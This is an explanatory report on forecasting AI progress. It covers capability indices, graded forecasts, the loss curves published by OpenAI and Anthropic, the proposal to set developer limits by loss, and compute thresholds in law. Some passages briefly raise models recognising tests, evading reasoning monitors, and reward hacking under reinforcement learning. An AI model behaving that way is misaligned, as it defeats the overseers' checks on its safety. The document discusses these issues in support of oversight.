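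Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's time horizons also grew faster from around 2024, which makes it less likely that the speed-up comes from how either measure was built. Progress may have sped up again since then. In its November 2026 report on Anthropic, METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic has an internal version of the ECI, the AECI, which it also uses as a trigger in its testing rules.

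Lewis's argument that capability has no good y-axis applies to all these rates. An index point has no meaning outside the statistical model that defines it. If each point above the April 2024 level counted for only 8/15 as much, the same AI models would show no speed-up. With a matching change to its formula, the statistical model would predict every benchmark score exactly as well on the new scale. Rescaling would also bend a straight trend, so straight-line extrapolation from the same results would give different forecasts depending on the scale.

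Under the logistic formula, each extra point on the standard scale multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, but equal changes in the odds need not be equally useful. The main advantage of time horizons is that hours of human work are easier to interpret. However, Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch means that equal multiples of hours aren't equally hard to gain.

Changing the scale does not change how the models rank or when one of them first passes a particular test. A forecaster can therefore use any scale to predict when models will reach a given score on a given test, then check the result. Epoch AI chooses trends by how well they predict held-back data, which is useful for the same reason. This can show which scale and curve have produced the best forecasts so far, but not whether progress has doubled in a sense that does not depend on the scale.

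### METR's revised tests

By the autumn of 2026, the best models had become too capable for Time Horizon 1.1. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements covering publicly available models and abilities relevant to AI research. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

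*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Starting from Opus 4.5's original estimate, the horizon would have reached 16 hours after a year if it doubled every seven months, and 33 hours if it doubled every 4.3 months. A 40-hour week is much closer to the faster forecast, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact. At the latest rate, the horizon would reach a working month in a little over seven months.

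METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement. The models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful. When every result is a failure, a forecaster has no rate of improvement to extend. OpenAI had the same difficulty with its GPT-4 forecast and had to leave out problems that its smaller models never solved.

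## Forecasts scored against what happened

The dates in many published AI predictions have now passed. The results test more than curve fitting, because forecasters can combine trend lines with expert knowledge and guesswork. The most useful predictions include probabilities as well as a best guess. If a forecaster gives 90% ranges for many questions, about nine in ten results should fall inside them.

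### A contest on mathematics problems

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Participants on the forecasting platform Hypermind competed for prizes by giving probability distributions for these scores. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by mid-2022, but the best score was 50.3%.

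They also underestimated progress on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, where AI scored 67.5% against a forecast of 57.1%. Both results fell outside their 90% ranges. Progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

Weak incentives may explain part of this, since the average payout was about $20 per question. The platform also limited how wide some ranges could be. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI's score on MATH in 2026 would be higher than the score it actually reached in 2022.

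The size of the miss depended heavily on when one model's result came out. Google's Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers released the result on the day the question closed. If they had released it a day later, the contest would have recorded about 7%, and the same forecasts would have looked slightly too optimistic. The forecasters' main mistake was giving almost no probability to a jump that large.

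The next round of forecasts was more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored predictions for mid-2023, including some that Steinhardt had registered a year earlier. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

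Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind the forecasts. Larger models drove the gains on MMLU, as predicted, but Steinhardt had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data too. On MATH, GPT-4 reached 84.3% by running code soon after the closing date. That score would not have counted even if it had come in time, because the question excluded calculators.

### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

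A much larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on earlier questions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

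| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models drove all four outcomes, so the probabilities in each column can't be multiplied as if the outcomes were independent. Doing so gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, which would be strong evidence that both groups underestimated AI. If the four always happened together or not at all, their joint probability could be as high as the smallest figure in each column, 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. Both groups probably did underestimate AI, but four linked questions are much weaker evidence of that than four independent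 ones.

General pessimism about technology does not explain the misses, because the same people were too optimistic about two other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by a factor of more than 30.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that never happened. Both rules suit such questions, so their success gives little guidance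 on AI benchmarks, where assuming no change would have been a very bad forecast.

### The 2025 survey and the expert panel

In late 2024, the AI Digest opened a survey focused on AI. It drew 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field and expecting rapid progress. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised several of the scores respondents started from, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes. The table uses the later starting scores where they changed and takes the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

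| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
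| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high, hardly better than assuming no progress after o3, which would have been 9 points too low. Some respondents had reasoned that scores rise quickly through the steep middle of an S-curve, but scores on this benchmark stalled. The median forecast for Cybench was too low. According to Epoch AI, some forecasters ignored existing trends, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking.

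The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure, but many respondents' extrapolations would have been too low even from the correct one. The companies' combined annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed it would grow two- to threefold a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Forecasts of dangerous abilities may therefore be less reliable than the benchmark results suggest, though this was a single question.

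*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing expert panel, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April.

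Todd blames two habits. One was hedging between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, when continuing the recent trend would have done better. The other was thinking in percentage points. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. The MATH miss of 2022 is somewhat smaller on the logistic scale that capability indices use, where progress was about four times what Hypermind's forecasters expected, compared with more than seven times in percentage points.

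Experts still seem reluctant to extend the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later wave of the panel, in which the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from three hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings. At METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts' date implies a doubling time of roughly three years, which would be a sharp slowdown.

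The forecast that looks furthest off concerns mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

### Predictions that ran ahead of events

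Some forecasters expected too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, five of which have been settled. Only the one about a mathematical olympiad medal came true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code by then. The site selects the boldest public claims, so its 20% hit rate doesn't represent forecasting in general. Todd finds that company leaders were only a little too optimistic overall, since what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

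The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions for the coming year. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. A hit rate like this is hard to interpret without probabilities, because authors can raise it by choosing safer predictions. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Of the essay's eight main predictions, it grades three as on track, one as wrong (that open-source models would fade) and four as still unsettled.

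The most detailed record of this kind is for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. It gave each measure a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

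The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was among its worst misses. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than the predicted June. Its annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The speed-up of AI research by AI was well behind the forecast, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how large it was in early 2025.

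This overall figure depends on choices the graders made. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, although Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse indicator. The time horizon is on pace, at 1.04, when compared with a central run of their original forecasting model, but scores only 0.66 when compared with the curve they first published, which contained an error. A preliminary update in July raised the overall pace to about 0.75, and by August the estimate was 0.7 to 0.9 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

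If events after the scenario's publication in April 2025 unfold at 0.65 times its pace, superintelligence would arrive around mid-2029. At 0.9, it would arrive in spring 2028. A pace below 1 is roughly what the authors should have expected, since 2027 was their most likely year and their median dates were somewhat later. Some measures have moved faster than the scenario predicted. Todd notes that the scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

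### From short-run accuracy to long-run forecasts

Most of the benchmarks in these contests were chosen because models did badly on them. A test on which the best model scores 7% leaves far more room for unexpectedly high scores than for unexpectedly low ones, and developers often work hard to improve on the tests that forecasters watch. Underestimates on MATH or FrontierMath therefore don't show that people underestimate AI progress in general.

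Another problem is that most of the scored forecasts ran one to three years ahead, and over a year or so steady and accelerating growth can look alike. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted the year's results no better than people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate in the tournament, with incentives to share good arguments, barely changed either side's views. A regulator choosing between two forecasts for 2035 can't safely pick the forecaster with the better score for 2025.

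### The revisions of November 2026

Long-range forecasts have mostly moved to earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2033, whereas their median had once been 50 years away. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict which way the next revision will go. Kokotajlo's two moves in the same direction could easily be chance, but the Metaculus shift is harder to explain that way.

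The project made a much larger change on 10 November. Its new forecasts are for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather use AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, had given even odds of this before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

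Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in pace and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from these estimates that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, which was less than three months old, the probability of that much speed-up by November was below 4%.

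The 1.7 figure is itself uncertain. It comes from crediting AI with 80% of a doubling in the overall pace, measured on a logarithmic scale. METR's range for the overall pace runs from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation would give 1.2 at the low end and 2.4 at the high end. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the central figure would fall below 1.4.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several simple extrapolations to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent growth of AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of the project's full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027, although adding an estimate for May 2026 made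 the date later.

Several of the methods depend on information from one company, which makes their rough agreement less reassuring. In August, forecasts based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue had also agreed, which the authors took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. Another weakness is that the filtered model relies on runs to which the model itself assigned very low probability, and the authors could not firmly establish why the model had gone wrong.

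Others moved in the same direction. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz also thinks much of the change was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace.

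These forecasts can be checked unusually soon. By January 2028, it should be clear whether the superhuman researcher was developed by the forecast date. However, the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If governments or companies pause, as the project recommends, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

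## Loss data published by developers, and the proposal to set limits by loss

On 22 November 2026, twelve days after the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. AI companies usually keep such data secret, and Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss curve.

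OpenAI measures loss as log-perplexity on a fixed set of its own code that it holds back from training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A more recent model reached about 0.76. The calculation uses natural logarithms (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026), so the three losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

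### A bend after the last data point

Cotra and Denain plotted OpenAI's losses by release date and fitted two joined straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

A forecaster who extended the first line would have been badly wrong. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a loss of about 0.904. At the line's rate of 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen to 0.76 in late 2030, but OpenAI reached that level by November 2026. Giving more weight to recent models would have made the forecast worse, because most of the early fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years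 later.

The bend came after the last data point, so no curve fitted to data through 2025 could have located it. Knowing what caused the trend would have been more useful. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had already reached 0.876, which showed that bigger training runs still lowered the loss. That September, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that OpenAI had focused on further training a smaller model, and that this was probably temporary. A forecaster who took this seriously had reason to expect a steeper fall but could not have predicted its size from this evidence.

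### Why the loss began to fall faster

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI simply returned to larger pretraining runs after a long delay. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, by this account, while its researchers went on finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, long enough for another very large run. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

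A rough calculation supports gw. In the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, loss falls with compute as C^−0.05. Starting from a loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 corresponds to 1.6 times as much effective compute (compute multiplied by gains in efficiency), and a fall of 0.156 corresponds to about 45 times as much. At the growth rates given earlier, effective compute rises about 30-fold a year, so the small fall in loss over the slow years looks stranger than the large fall over the fast months. The exact factors mean little, because the exponent comes from experiments on different text and the calculation ignores the floor on loss.

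Roughly a sixth of the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 also only brought loss back to GPT-4.5's level. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a large drop in loss for the November model and a clear gain in capability over Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI's delay can't explain a drop at Anthropic, although one model is weak evidence of an industry-wide change.

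Faster research could affect both companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents evidence that AI agents help its researchers write code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI believes that these tools are meaningfully speeding up research, but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than coding speed or the number of experiments. Faster research does not easily explain the bend itself, because models released near it must have relied largely on research from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI describes changes in its researchers' work during 2026. Agents could more easily have contributed to the later part of the fall.

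Better training data is another candidate. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include. In Patel and Han's small experiments, described earlier, better data saved more compute than better model design. But the philosopher Toby Ord has objected that, because OpenAI tests its models on code, adding code to the training data could lower the reported loss by more than it improves the model in general.

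In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found little sign of such a distortion in open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov measured loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, using only text from after the models' training data ended, and the three sets of losses correlated strongly. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, but it doesn't show what OpenAI changed in its own training mix.

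Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measures loss. Mowshowitz, writing on Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Random error is unlikely to have produced the bend, because every model predicts the same text and an unusually hard passage raises all their losses. But a small test set could still happen to resemble the newer models' training data more than it resembles the older models' data.

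A more specific worry is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Its chart may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer turns the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would then score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. GPT-4o's score of 0.904 would therefore understate its improvement by about 0.05. Correcting for this would nearly double the early slope, so the later slope would be about four times as steep as the early one instead of seven. However, the switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused a bend in 2026.

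gw's explanation fits the timing best, and nothing in the public data rules out a contribution from the others. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. The answer matters for forecasts. A company catching up after a delay should eventually return to a slower pace, while faster research could keep the loss falling quickly.

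It is also unclear how much the bend matters for what the models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices, the ECI and the MCI, show no matching break. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss is measured one token at a time, whereas a model taking a benchmark can often write out long reasoning first. If models used to improve mainly by reasoning better and now improve mainly by predicting text better, loss would bend while capability rose steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

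### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki published the data to support a proposal that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. The limits would use loss because a model that predicts text well can also compress it, and Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in compression. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. Pachocki's example milestone is a successor to the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

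KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for companies to slow AI development together, but there was no agreed way to measure its pace. The proposal to set limits by loss partly addresses that problem.

A fixed limit on training compute becomes looser as pretraining methods improve. A fixed limit on loss avoids this problem because loss already reflects those improvements. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers loss much better than compute alone.

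Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the same time, Pachocki expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable and models to become better at recognising tests. The time left to prepare depends on which of the two rates of decline in log-perplexity continues. Starting from 0.76, a model would reach this range within about five months at the faster rate and in almost three years at the slower one.

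### Inferring abilities from loss

Pachocki bases his case for the window on what models could do at earlier losses. GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, could converse fluently enough to make ChatGPT possible, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. But Pachocki matched these abilities to losses after they had appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

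The window's position on the loss scale also doesn't imply a jump in ability. At a loss of 0.69, a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of one half, compared with 47% at 0.76. Any expectation of a jump has to come from the pattern of past models, which differed in their reinforcement learning and in how long they could reason, as well as in loss.

Ivanov's data provide better evidence about general capability. For 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted the ECI score from pretraining loss and release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of their progress would have happened without any improvement in loss.

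These results support using loss as one indicator of general capability within the range Ivanov studied, but not assigning a particular ability to a loss that no model has reached. The 90% figure describes how well the formula fits the 19 models it is based on. An ECI score doesn't show whether a model can discover a new proof or help someone attack a power grid.

A lower loss need not mean more correct answers, even on the prediction task itself. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a lower loss only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose two models answer questions with two options each. One gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% and is right 80% of the time, for a loss of 0.53. The other gives its preferred answer 97% and is right 85% of the time, for a loss of 0.55. The second model is more accurate but has a higher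 loss because confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote the company's reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

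Kaplan supports this by comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have allowed OpenAI to build o3 but not the less capable GPT-4.5.

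Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise a lot while loss barely changes. They are weaker evidence of how much loss matters over a wider range, because the OpenAI models in the table differ in loss by only 0.028. Loss fell about five times as much from GPT-4o to the model with a loss of 0.76.

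Pachocki had already acknowledged part of this point in the original post, writing that loss leaves out advances beyond pretraining and that reasoning at length before an answer doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

### How developers could respond to a limit

A developer could also raise a model's measured loss without making the model much less useful. Kaplan warns that choices about training and the format of the test can change the measured loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

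Anyone would notice that trick, but milder ones might work. Suppose a developer makes its model put a tenth of its probability, at every step, on a token that never occurs in real text. The loss would rise by 0.105, so a loss of 0.70 would become about 0.81. The developer could later block that token and recover the original model.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training data and algorithms and retrain models to bring out hidden abilities. Auditors might still struggle to tell cheating from legitimate research. A company could have good reasons to change its tokenizer or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could affect the measured loss. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, except when a developer deliberately sabotages it on a known dataset.

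Kaplan also objects that even developers who follow the rule honestly will have a stronger incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning if they can't lower the loss, and that this could be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Training that rewards results can teach a model to obtain the reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone.

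If Ivanov's 52% carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Across the 95% interval, progress would continue at between 35% and 75% of its original speed. Ivanov isn't sure the figure would carry over, particularly once a cap left later training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Companies would probably move staff and chips into those areas, so the slowdown could be smaller than the past trend suggests.

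Researchers could also keep improving pretraining methods in small experiments while the cap was in force. Larsen and colleagues warn that this unused progress would build up. A company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could then catch up quickly. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument and prefers limits on the compute companies use.

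Larsen and colleagues nevertheless favour the proposal, even as a simple pause of a few months on reaching lower losses. They think a temporary delay would still give time for safety work, and that companies could extend the rule later with limits on reinforcement learning and algorithmic research. Kaplan's worry about riskier training is harder to answer with later limits, because the harm could come before then.

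### Comparing companies

A shared limit also needs a shared measure of loss, which the two published curves don't provide. Each company tests on its own code, and Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more pieces than OpenAI's does. For example, one tokenizer might turn 1,000 characters of code into 250 tokens and another might turn them into 320. A model with a loss of 0.80 per token on the 250 tokens has a total loss of 200, while a model with a loss of 0.64 per token on the 320 tokens has a total of about 205. The second model's loss per token is 20% lower, but it is slightly worse at predicting the code.

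Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, but the two companies' code would still differ. Repetitive code is easier to predict, and a model may do better on code that resembles its training data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from Kaplan's post, that for these reasons readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one dataset for testing every company's models. Several OpenAI employees responded to Davidmanheim's criticism by saying that adjusting for tokenizers wouldn't be hard and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that it's unfair to make other companies argue for an adjustment that the proposal could have included from the start.

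The two companies agree that loss is a useful sign of progress and that a limit based on it would need other measures too. Both want the pace of development to depend on whether people can oversee the systems. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research, and says that Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage. Pachocki has not yet named a figure for the first limit or a body to judge whether a company has crossed it.

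## Compute thresholds in law: what they assume and how the assumptions have fared

Existing laws, unlike the proposed limits on loss, have definite figures, and lawmakers set them in training compute.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | The Commission |
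| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report; the largest companies also publish a safety framework | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Close to California's | The state legislature |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Notify the government, share the results of safety tests, report on security | The Secretary of Commerce |

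EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, though its provider can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on evidence such as benchmark results or number of users. It can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission kept the threshold at 10²⁵ and added a lower one, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It also treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

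California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to a California Assembly analysis, a company that crosses only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. A company that also has annual revenue above $500 million must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The act prescribes no particular safety standard. According to the legislature's summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, these larger companies can also confidentially send the state their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

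New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The legislature originally combined the 10²⁶ figure with a test of $100 million in computing costs, but amendments agreed at signing brought the act's scope close to that of California's SB 53. One difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and depends on severity in California. Illinois now has a similar law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) traces both it and the RAISE Act to SB 53.

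The 10²⁶ threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the federal government has since relied on voluntary arrangements, including a White House accord of September 2026. The main threshold was well above the compute used to train the models of its day. In the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model over 10²⁶ FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, released a month after the revocation. The order also covered training that was under way or planned, so a company could have been required to report before Grok-3's release.

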